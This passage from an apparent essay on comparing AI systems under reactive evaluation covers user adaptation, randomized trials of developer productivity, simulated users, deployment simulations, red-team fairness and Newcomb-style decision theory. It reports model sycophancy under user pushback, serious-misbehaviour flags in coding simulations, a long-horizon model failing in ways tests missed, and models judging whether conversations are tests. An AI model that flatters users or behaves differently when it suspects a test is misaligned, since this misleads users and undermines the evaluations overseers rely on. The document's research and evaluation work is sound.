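An evaluator can avoid the mismatch by replaying a conversation up to a chosen message and scoring only the new target's next reply, as OpenAI did when it forecast the behaviour of unreleased models. The replay then contains no later messages written in response to a different target's reply. To study longer exchanges, the evaluator can start every target from the same saved point and let the auditor continue live. The auditor should begin each continuation with the same memory, or it will use what it learned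 from one target against the next.

Another option is to have the simulated user react according to fixed rules. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps. One model reads the target's reply and records what it did, such as asking a question or breaking a constraint. Fixed rules then choose the user's next move, such as supplying information or pointing out a contradiction, and another model puts that move into words. Two targets whose replies have the same effect on the task should therefore get the same kind of response, even if their wording differs. These rules are easier to inspect than a free auditor's judgement, but the method still relies on a model to read each reply correctly, and the simulated user can't pursue a weakness that the designers of the rules didn't anticipate.

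## How can policies be compared when users adapt to them?

Simulated users stop reacting when the conversation ends, but real users keep adapting for months. They choose which system to use, so a free chatbot and an expensive coding agent attract different people. They also choose which tasks to give the system. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value they created as well as their speed, because the two can differ when AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. If they would never have built it by hand, the dashboard is probably worth less than ten hours of work.

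Users also learn how to word their requests and how closely to check the results. Someone who trusts a system may stop checking, so fewer of its mistakes are noticed. Even within one conversation, the user's reaction can make the test harder. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which people pushed back, compared with 9% of conversations without pushback. A model that gives a frank first answer may get more pushback than one that flatters the user, and so be tested under harder conditions.

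### A safer system with more incidents

Suppose two similar departments use different AI agents. Each department has 700 routine jobs a month and 300 risky ones, such as changing a live database. System A causes an incident in 0.1% of routine jobs and 2% of risky ones, and system B's rates are twice as high. Staff have learned to trust A with everything. They give B only 50 of the risky jobs and do the other 250 themselves, with a 3% chance of an incident each time. The average monthly figures are:

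| | Department with A | Department with B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs given to the system | 700 | 700 |
| Risky jobs given to the system | 300 | 50 |
| Incidents the system causes | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Incidents staff cause on the remaining risky jobs | 0 | 7.5 |
| All incidents | 6.7 | 10.9 |

A log of AI incidents would show about twice as many for A, although A is the safer system for both kinds of job. Dividing by the number of jobs doesn't help, because A's rate is still higher, 0.67% compared with B's 0.45%. The log also leaves out the incidents that staff cause on work they don't trust B to do. When those are counted too, the department with A is better off.

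### What random assignment balances

Real departments would also differ in their staff and their work. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the systems at random, so the two groups start out alike apart from chance differences, but they may become different as users adapt. If staff initially give either system only 50 risky jobs, A causes 1.7 incidents in the first month and B causes 3.4. As A's users come to trust it with all 300, its count rises to 6.7, and the ranking reverses.

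Both results are correct. The later one estimates what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call performative risk, which is each system's failure rate in the situations it brings about. It shows that giving people A leads to more AI incidents, but not that A handles a given job less safely.

Comparing the systems only on risky jobs would reveal A's advantage here. But sorting jobs by risk after assignment can bring back the bias that randomisation removed, because staff may give A the most dangerous of the risky jobs and B the mildest. An evaluator should therefore classify each job before anyone knows which system will do it.

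The evaluator can also let users adapt for several months and then send a small random sample of their jobs to the other system. When the results are scaled up to the full workload, B would cause 13.4 incidents on the jobs of A's users, compared with 6.7 for A. On the jobs of B's users, A would cause 1.7 and B 3.4. This gives the evaluator all four scores, S(A, A), S(B, A), S(A, B) and S(B, B), on live work. The sample has to be small enough that users don't adapt to the switch, and someone should review the results of risky jobs before they take effect.

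Randomising individuals also assumes that one person's system doesn't affect anyone else's results. Colleagues break this assumption when they share prompts, or when a programmer using B builds on code that A wrote. A system's effects can also change when it goes from a few users to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routing app that tries a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. The other road stays clear if only a few drivers follow the app around a traffic jam, but fills up if everyone does. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large the model's error could be after the wider release. These limits depend on the number of trial users and the share of them who changed their behaviour, and they loosen as that share grows.

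A *cluster design* reduces the influence of users on one another by assigning whole teams or companies to a system. The trial must be larger, because people in the same team tend to have similar results. If differences between teams account for a tenth of the variation in results, a trial with teams of 20 needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many people as one that randomises individuals.

A *switchback design* randomly assigns each period to system A or B, and all users get that system. Users carry their habits from one period into the next, so the evaluator can discard the data from the start of each period, as with the batches in online learning. This works if people adjust within days, but not if trust takes months to build. Early enthusiasm may also fade while skill grows, so the evaluator should report results by time since assignment instead of one average for the whole trial.

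### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which developers chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. The 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the developer first predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. Developers who used AI worked mainly with the code editor Cursor Pro and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

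The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues could correct for this because they had the developers' predictions from before the coin flip.

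Listing the tasks in advance did not completely keep the amount of work constant. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per predicted hour when they could use AI, so they may have made some tasks bigger. This probably doesn't explain the slowdown, since those who reported expanding their tasks were slowed down less. The trial also measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, not of using it. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers didn't use AI in 16.4% of the tasks that allowed it.

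A follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither result rules out a slowdown. METR considers both estimates unreliable, mainly because of choices the participants made.

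More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

Holding back tasks can make a trial underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight of them would take nine hours each and two would take two hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial compares 80 hours with 72, and the measured saving is 10%. A fair coin flip still decides whether the developer can use AI on each task in the trial, but the developer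 left out the other two to avoid the risk of doing them without AI.

Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but it considers the data only very weak evidence of how much larger.

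Another METR study had the opposite bias from the trial, which lost tasks for which AI was most useful. METR (2026) estimated from January transcripts that seven of its technical staff would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long to do their tasks without Claude Code. The transcripts covered only tasks that staff had chosen to do with the tool, so METR treats the figures as a soft upper bound on the overall gain.

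METR is considering several new designs. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop participants from choosing them but make the work less like their own. It could assign each developer to work either always or never with AI, but this might put off even more people. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to comply. A trial comparing two AI systems should have fewer refusals, since nobody has to give up AI, but the same problem could return if participants think one system is much worse.

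### What public arenas hold equal

Public arenas avoid differences between groups of users by having each visitor vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Both models get the same message at the same moment, and neither benefits from its reputation. Neither has influenced the message during the session, but visitors bring habits they learned from other models. A model that works best with an unfamiliar style of prompting may therefore do worse than it would with experienced users.

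If the visitor continues, the next message usually goes to both models, even though their conversations so far are different. Suppose someone asks for a dinner menu for six. Model A asks about allergies, while model B suggests noodles with peanut sauce. The visitor replies that one guest can't eat nuts, which answers A's question but looks like a correction in B's conversation. B may now produce a safe menu only because A asked, so the final vote doesn't compare the conversations that the two models would have had separately.

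Counting only the votes visitors cast right after the first answers avoids this problem, but it leaves out any skill that takes several turns to show. It may also over-represent clear-cut comparisons, because visitors who can't decide are more likely to continue. An arena could instead give each visitor one model for a whole conversation and compare ratings between visitors. This would require more visitors, because some people give higher ratings than others whichever model they use. Even then, a short visit can't show how people would use a model after months of practice.

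### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users can react separately to each model without exposing anyone to an unreleased system, but they may react differently from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from customers of an airline and a shop. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

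The simulators tended to be more patient and forthcoming than people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of messages were short, compared with 29% for people, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulators tended to supply names, order numbers and dates at once, and they rarely complained when something went wrong. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies that found standard chat models too predictable and cooperative to stand in for users.

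Simulators distort the ranking of agents only if they raise some agents' scores more than others. They may do this by volunteering missing details, which hides the advantage of an agent that is good at drawing them out. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often this changes a ranking. Their human customers were also playing a role, and people with their own money at stake might have been even less patient.

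*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the simulator. If two published scores used different simulators, a smaller gap between them could therefore come from the simulators alone. The simulated users overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so they could hide a difference between systems that matters mainly to those groups.

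More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users, and instructions based on how the models differed from people did not fix this. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini such instructions on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

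People's verdicts can't simply replace the automatic ones, however. Of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, the human customers judged 70.6% successful. Some of these may have been valid solutions that the benchmark didn't count. In others, customers may have missed a mistake in a database they couldn't see.

These simulations also start from tasks the evaluator has chosen. They can show how a customer reacts to a bad answer, but not whether that customer would switch to a rival or bring harder work next month.

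### Recorded conversations as a forecast

Recorded conversations start from what real users asked, but when a new model writes only the next reply, the test leaves out the user's reaction to it. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) nevertheless reports a modest median error of 1.5-fold in OpenAI's forecasts for its GPT-5 models. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would therefore be 15 or about 6.7. The method could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

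The recordings also resembled real use to the model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the continued conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of samples from each group of traditional tests.

Users' requests can change even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's release than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Still, an evaluator who compares last spring's incidents under one model with this autumn's under another could easily mistake a change in use for a difference between models. Williams and colleagues suggest continuing the most recent conversations available.

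Older conversations gave less accurate predictions. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers can therefore learn something from public conversations, but not enough to settle a close comparison.

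An evaluator's choice of recordings can also favour one model. Anthropic tested new Claude models on conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. The new model read the old replies as its own, which made it harder to change course, and Anthropic describes the conditions as deliberately adverse. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. If some of the conversations came from Opus 4.6's own failures, the selection put that model at a disadvantage, as happens in a benchmark built against one model. The conversations also came only from people who had pressed the feedback button, so the test doesn't measure how often either model is sycophantic in ordinary use.

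Agents are harder to test this way because their next steps depend on files and websites that may have changed since the recording. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the responses of an agent's tools. When the simulator had only basic information, a judge comparing a simulated run with a real one picked the simulated run as real 11.6% of the time. When it had the original files, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

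OpenAI has since compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better on that kind of work. But serious incidents may not halve after release, because employees may trust Astra with riskier jobs, as the staff in the earlier example did with system A.

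Some situations arise only once a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. A small first release like this exposes fewer people to such failures, but its users have had little time to adapt, so the incident rate in the first weeks may be a poor guide to the rate a year later.

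## When is a reactive test unfair in itself?

The designs so far try to allow for the test's reactions when comparing scores, but some reactions seem unfair in themselves. If a red team attacks a system harder because it dislikes the company that made it, the score depends partly on who made the system. Harder attacks are arguably justified, though, if the team is responding to a careless answer the system has just given. Decision theorists, who study how agents should make choices, have tried to distinguish fair from unfair reactions in thought experiments where the world reacts to the agent.

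### Newcomb's problem

The best-known of these thought experiments is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

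| | Predictor expected box B only | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three theories of how to choose:

- An agent who follows *causal decision theory* picks the act that will cause the best outcome. The predictor has already left, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column of the table, so this agent takes both.
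- An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* picks the act that would be the best news. Taking only box B would be a sign that the million is probably there, and is worth $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for taking both. This agent takes only box B.
- An agent who follows *functional decision theory* asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The predictor has an accurate model of that procedure, so a different output would probably have meant a different prediction. This agent also takes only box B.

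Evidential and functional decision theory disagree about other problems. In one imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. The evidential agent refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The functional agent smokes, as the causal agent does, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's decisions.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves proposed functional decision theory, which many philosophers reject. Wolfgang Schwarz, for example, holds that it is rational to take both boxes even when both are transparent and the agent can see the million, although people who take only one box usually end up richer. The "why ain'cha rich" argument is about whether their wealth shows that they chose well. Causal decision theorists also complain that Newcomb's problem unfairly punishes rational agents.

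### Rewarding a choice or a way of choosing

Anyone can make a bad decision rule win by designing a game to reward it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who always picks the option that comes first alphabetically, and a predictor who rewards such agents and punishes everyone else. A causal decision theorist could argue that Newcomb's predictor does the same for agents who take one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice she expects. If the options are "one box" and "two boxes", the alphabetical agent takes one box because O comes before T, while the functional agent takes one box to get the million. Newcomb's predictor treats the two agents alike because they make the same choice, but the alphabetical predictor rewards only the alphabetical agent.

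Under one informal definition, a problem is *fair* if the agent has accurate beliefs and its payoff depends only on how it acts in "the dilemma at hand". Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition.

The first condition excludes problems in which someone deceives the agent. For example, an agent who wrongly believes that the predictor tosses a coin will take both boxes under any of the three theories. The predictor will probably have foreseen this, so the agent gets only $1,000, but the false belief caused the loss.

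The second condition excludes rewards and penalties for the decision procedure itself, such as a prize for everyone who follows evidential decision theory. It also excludes payments for behaviour in other dilemmas. For example, a mind reader might give $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, without presenting the boxes. Causal agents would collect the money and functional agents would not, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not count this against functional decision theory. They concede that no theory does best in every possible problem, but say that functional decision theory appears to match or beat its rivals in fair problems, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem where it loses.

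A predictor can make mistakes without making the problem unfair. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor who is right 75% of the time. Taking only box B is then worth $750,000 on average, and taking both is worth $251,000, whoever the agent is. The problem would be unfair if the predictor were right 99% of the time about some agents and 60% of the time about others. Two agents who both took only box B would then average $990,000 and $600,000, because one of them is harder to predict.

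### Behaviour in situations that never arise

The phrase "the dilemma at hand" is unclear because a payoff can depend on what an agent would do in a situation it never meets. In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a damaging secret unless the agent pays her $1,000. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment. Causal and evidential agents would pay, so she blackmails them. A functional agent would refuse, so she never blackmails it and it keeps its $1,000.

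In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) built similar test environments for reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards. These environments can run a copy of the program to test what it would do in other situations. In one, Tempting Button, a button appears on 25% of turns. The program gains 1 point for pressing it and loses 1 for ignoring it. On the other turns, the program's action doesn't affect its score. It loses 1 point if it would have pressed a button had there been one, and otherwise gains 1.

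An agent that always presses the button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points per turn, while one that never presses it averages +0.5. Yet when there is a button, pressing it always scores higher than ignoring it. Four standard learning programs averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 after 100,000 steps. Alexander and colleagues explain that the simulation leaves no trace in the real agent's memory, so the agent can hardly discover why it loses points when there is no button unless it considers what it would do if there were one.

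Whether Tempting Button is fair depends on where the dilemma begins and ends. If each turn is a separate dilemma, the agent loses points on most turns for its behaviour on others. If the whole run is one dilemma, how the agent responds to buttons is part of its behaviour in that dilemma, and the game is fair.

Alexander and colleagues also describe two agents that always take the same actions as each other but get different scores. The first agent would choose *a* in any circumstances. The second would also choose *a*, except immediately after a particular history in which it had chosen *b*. That history can never occur, because the second agent never chooses *b* in the first place. An environment that simulates this history, and rewards only agents that would choose *a* after it, gives the first agent 1 point and the second 0.

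### The copy game

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different difficulty in a footnote. In their example, someone has a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. If the copy goes left, everyone who goes left loses and everyone who goes right wins, whatever their reasons. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows causal decision theory, might win. The game is clearly stacked against Fiona, even though the payoff depends only on behaviour.

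They suggest comparing Fiona's result when she has to act differently from Fiona with Carl's result when he has to act differently from Carl. They say it is unclear how to find the matching problem in general, or whether one always exists.

Choosing at random helps Fiona only a little. Suppose there are ten boxes and the prize is in the one that her copy is least likely to choose. The least likely of ten options has a probability of at most 10%, so Fiona has at most a 10% chance of getting the prize. Another agent who can work out how the copy chooses can take the box with the prize.

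A designer can build such a game against any decision theory by working out what a follower of the theory would do in that game, then giving the second prize to everyone who does that and the first prize to everyone who does something else. So no theory can come first in every problem where the same action always earns the same payoff. *A primer on provability logic* links to formal work on these "evil" problems. Researchers can use provability logic, the study of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to define a game that refers to an agent's behaviour in that same game.

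In this formal work, a problem is fair if one can prove that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. In every fair problem, an agent that starts with enough true facts about which actions lead to which outcomes will choose the best action. The difficulty remains, because adding these facts creates a new agent. The copy of the original agent no longer matches it, but a designer could build another game against the new agent.

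Cooper and colleagues use a different formal model. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action, and a function F maps π to the behaviour of the predictor or of any other part of the world that depends on the agent. Two agents with the same π therefore always get the same treatment. The alphabetical predictor does not fit this model, because she distinguishes between such agents. The copy game fits, because Fiona's copy behaves the same way whoever is playing.

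Problems with several agents are harder to classify, because one agent's decisions can make another's unfair. A bank that lends only to another bank's customers appears to judge applicants by what they have done. But if the other bank accepts only people with blue eyes, the first bank is also selecting by eye colour.

### Agents that can outthink the predictor

In another disputed problem, *agent simulates predictor*, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. It can work out whether the predictor has filled box B, and it then takes both boxes because this always pays $1,000 more. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but she can foresee by general reasoning that it will take both boxes, so she leaves box B empty. A simple program that always takes only box B gets the million.

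LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, has a page called *Agent Simulates Predictor* that collects posts about the problem, including one whose title is a question about whether it is fair. The argument that it is unfair is that the result depends on the agent's algorithm as well as its choice. If an agent would take only box B after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, the predictor might still leave the box empty. The counterargument is that a predictor who has watched the agent through many earlier rounds can learn its habits without understanding its code, and then only its behaviour matters.

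Some participants would rather look for a theory that handles such problems than exclude them, because similar situations arise in bargaining. Suppose two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to no more than 10, each player receives the amount they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. If one player knows that the other can foresee her choice, she can write 9 and leave the other to choose between 1 and nothing. The other player loses an even split because it can predict her.

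jaek (2019), in *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, takes a stricter view and doubts that a problem is fair when others have the agent's source code or a copy of it. jaek separates three ways of predicting an agent: simulating its inner workings, studying similar agents, and following the agent's own record. Of these, jaek calls only the first unfair. In a reply, a commenter called Vaniver argued that the point of calling a problem unfair is to accept poor results there in exchange for better results elsewhere. That is a good trade if the problem never occurs, but Vaniver expected agents to be reasoning about each other's source code fairly soon.

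### Learning when the environment depends on the policy

Even in a fair problem, an agent may not be able to learn the best policy by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied programs that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the one that looks best. Standard theory assumes the environment responds only to the program's actions. Bell and colleagues let the rewards and the situations that follow also depend on the program's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

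The paper's example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers cannot tell which kind of day it is, so they behave the same way on both, and careful driving performs better. If the company then makes all its cars careful, drivers learn this and cut in front of them. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily experiment correctly measured the two styles among drivers who did not know which to expect, but it did not measure what would happen once everyone knew the cars were careful.

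Bell and colleagues also give a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller payoffs. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor expects one box with probability p. Taking one box pays 10 if she expected it and 0 otherwise, and taking both pays 5 more in each case. One box is therefore worth 10p on average, and two are worth 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

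The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But at every value of p, a program that compares the two actions finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more. If the program settles on a policy at all, it will settle on taking both boxes every time, which earns 5.

Bell and colleagues proved that, under broad conditions, such programs can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that takes only actions that are optimal given that policy. Performative stability, in the earlier lending example, is a similar property. A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy, but a program may never reach it. In one problem, a traveller chooses between two cities while Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, tries to choose the same one. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, and a program that nearly always takes whichever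 action currently looks best cannot settle on that policy.

One remedy is to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues tested such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of decisions for agents that cannot assign a meaningful probability to every possibility. Where probabilities are missing, the agent judges each policy by its worst case.

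Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, always taking only the opaque box earns $10α on average, and always taking both earns $10(1 − α) + $1. Taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy on each side of this threshold. However, it had been given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that the agent can calculate the right policy for a known reactive environment, but not that it can discover how an unknown one reacts.

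Judging by the worst case also has a drawback. In another of their experiments, the option with the better chance of a reward sometimes carried a small risk of catastrophic loss. When 99% of the simulated worlds had this trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median expected loss relative to the best policy was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for an ordinary Bayesian agent that started out assuming traps were rare. When only 1% of worlds had the trap and the Bayesian agent knew this, the infra-Bayesian agent's median was 39.6 and the Bayesian agent's was 0.4. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops the mathematics of reactive problems further.

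### Which attackers pass?

Yudkowsky and Soares do not apply their definition to tests of AI systems, so any verdict on such tests is an inference from it. A test is most clearly fair when the attacker reacts only to the system's outputs during the test, because two systems that behave identically would then face the same attacks, apart from chance. For example, the CART software is responding to what a system did when it returns to a risk category where that system failed. But the model that writes CART's probes also receives a profile of the target. If the profile includes the maker's name and this influences the probes, that part of the test is unfair by their definition.

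A test whose attacker reacts to the maker's name is unfair for the same reason as one that uses the alphabetical predictor. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same system to several red teams, telling half of them that it comes from one company and half that it comes from another. Any difference between the two groups' results that is larger than chance must come from the name. The evaluator can hide the name, but some systems will reveal their maker when asked, and the name is then part of the output.

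An unfair test can still be informative. Real attackers know who makes the products they attack, and a company forecasting incidents needs a test in which attackers behave as they will after release. But the result would reflect both the product and its reputation, so it would be weak evidence about which system has the better safeguards.

An attacker who reads the weights is a less clear case. The weights determine how a system responds, so an attacker who uses them only to predict its outputs resembles Newcomb's predictor. A program can also read another's code without reacting to its exact form. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

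Two systems with identical outputs can have different weights, and a weakness may be easier to find in one set than in the other. Any prompt that breaks one system would also break the other, so the systems are equally exploitable, and the best possible attacker would do equally well against both. But an attacker with limited time might find the weakness in only one of them, just as a predictor with limited computing power can predict some agents and not others. Measured success rates can then differ between systems that behave identically. jaek's position implies that the test is unfair in any case. Evaluators who disagree should still give the attacker both systems' weights or neither's, unless they want the comparison to reflect the companies' decisions about publishing weights.

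Tests in which the attacker has already studied a system elsewhere are also disputed. If the attacker learned from the system's own earlier outputs, fairness depends on whether the study period counts as part of the test, as with the turns in Tempting Button. An evaluator could include that period and give the attacker the same opportunity to study every system. If the attacker studied an earlier version, the new system may score worse because of answers it never gave. Two new systems with identical outputs could get different scores because only one has a well-studied predecessor. This is unfair under a strict reading of the definition, though jaek accepts predictions based on similar agents.

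### Benchmarks, replays and audits

A benchmark made from one model's failures works like the copy game. The builders run model M, keep the questions it gets wrong, and in effect penalise any model that answers as M did. Every model gets the same questions, and two models with the same answers get the same score, so the benchmark meets the definition. But M is in Fiona's position, and Phang and colleagues found that models typically dropped several places in the rankings on sets they had been used to filter.

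The remedy in the footnote would compare M's score on the questions M failed with N's score on the questions N failed. If each model always gives the same answer to the same question, both score zero, and the only difference left is how many questions each filter keeps. If M's filter keeps 400 of 1,000 draft questions and N's keeps 500, M has the better score on the full draft, which the evaluator could have used from the start.

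The remedy works better for red-teaming. Running the attacks developed against A on both systems is a copy game that A is likely to lose. Separate searches with equal budgets instead compare S(A, A), A's score under attacks developed against A, with S(B, B), B's score under attacks developed against B. Neither system is certain to fail, because a search can find no weaknesses, so the comparison still provides information about the systems.

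Replaying a recorded conversation can put a new model in an impossible history, because the record may contain replies that the model would never have written. A history of this kind separates the two agents described by Alexander and colleagues. Two models could behave identically in every conversation they would actually have and still respond differently to the replay. That difference is a poor reason to prefer one of them for ordinary use, though the problem matters little if the evaluator wants to know how each model handles another model's mistakes.

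Audits have trouble meeting the requirement of accurate beliefs. An auditor such as Petri's invents its users, tools and emergencies, so a target has false beliefs unless it suspects a test. If one target suspects a test more often than another, the two face different decisions even when they read the same words. A strict reading of the definition would exclude almost every simulated test. A more practical standard is that the targets should find the scenarios about equally convincing.

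Users can also treat two systems fairly and still make them hard to compare. In the earlier example of two departments, staff gave system A more of the risky jobs because it had behaved well. This was fair under the definition, even though it led to more incidents for A.

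## Must the policies have had equal opportunities?

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if its payoffs depend only on what agents do. Other philosophers ask whether the agents had the same opportunities. On their view, one agent's better result proves little if that agent had more to gain from the start. Newcomb's problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, but many think it fails this second test.

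### The argument from riches

Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time. People who take only the opaque box average $900,000, and people who take both boxes average $101,000. In the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, one-boxers cite this gap as evidence that two-boxing is irrational.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had similarly argued in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the people she expects to act irrationally, irrational people will get rich.

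Lewis did not expect this to persuade one-boxers. He tried to construct a parallel problem for evidential decision theory, in which a predictor rewards whichever choice the theory counts as irrational, but he found that the story contradicts itself. Once the predictor has convincingly announced a large reward for a choice, making that choice is good news, so evidential decision theory recommends it. Evidential agents therefore never expect, when they choose, that only the option their theory counts as irrational will be richly rewarded, whereas causal agents do expect this in Newcomb's problem. Lewis called the result a standoff.

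### Blue eyes and a fair coin

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), defends two-boxers with a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and nothing for anyone else, and rarely misjudges eye colour. Each month a blue-eyed agent takes only the opaque box and a green-eyed agent takes both. The blue-eyed agent gets far richer despite leaving $1,000 behind each month. Wells argues that Newcomb's predictor does much the same if she works from brain scans. She gives the million to people whose brains have a certain property, and those people tend to take one box.

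Bluecomb shows that wealth alone doesn't prove good judgement, but the comparison with Newcomb's problem is disputable. Agents who know their own eye colour learn nothing from their choice about what is in the box, so even evidential decision theory tells them to take both boxes in Bluecomb, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, however, the choice is evidence about the money. The two sides disagree about whether the million is a gift from outside, like blue eyes, or something one-boxers can take credit for.

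*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2019) argues against the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. In debates about free will, philosophers imagine a neurosurgeon who will step in if a voter is about to choose the wrong candidate. The voter picks the right one unaided, so the neurosurgeon does nothing. Many philosophers say the voter still had no opportunity to vote otherwise.

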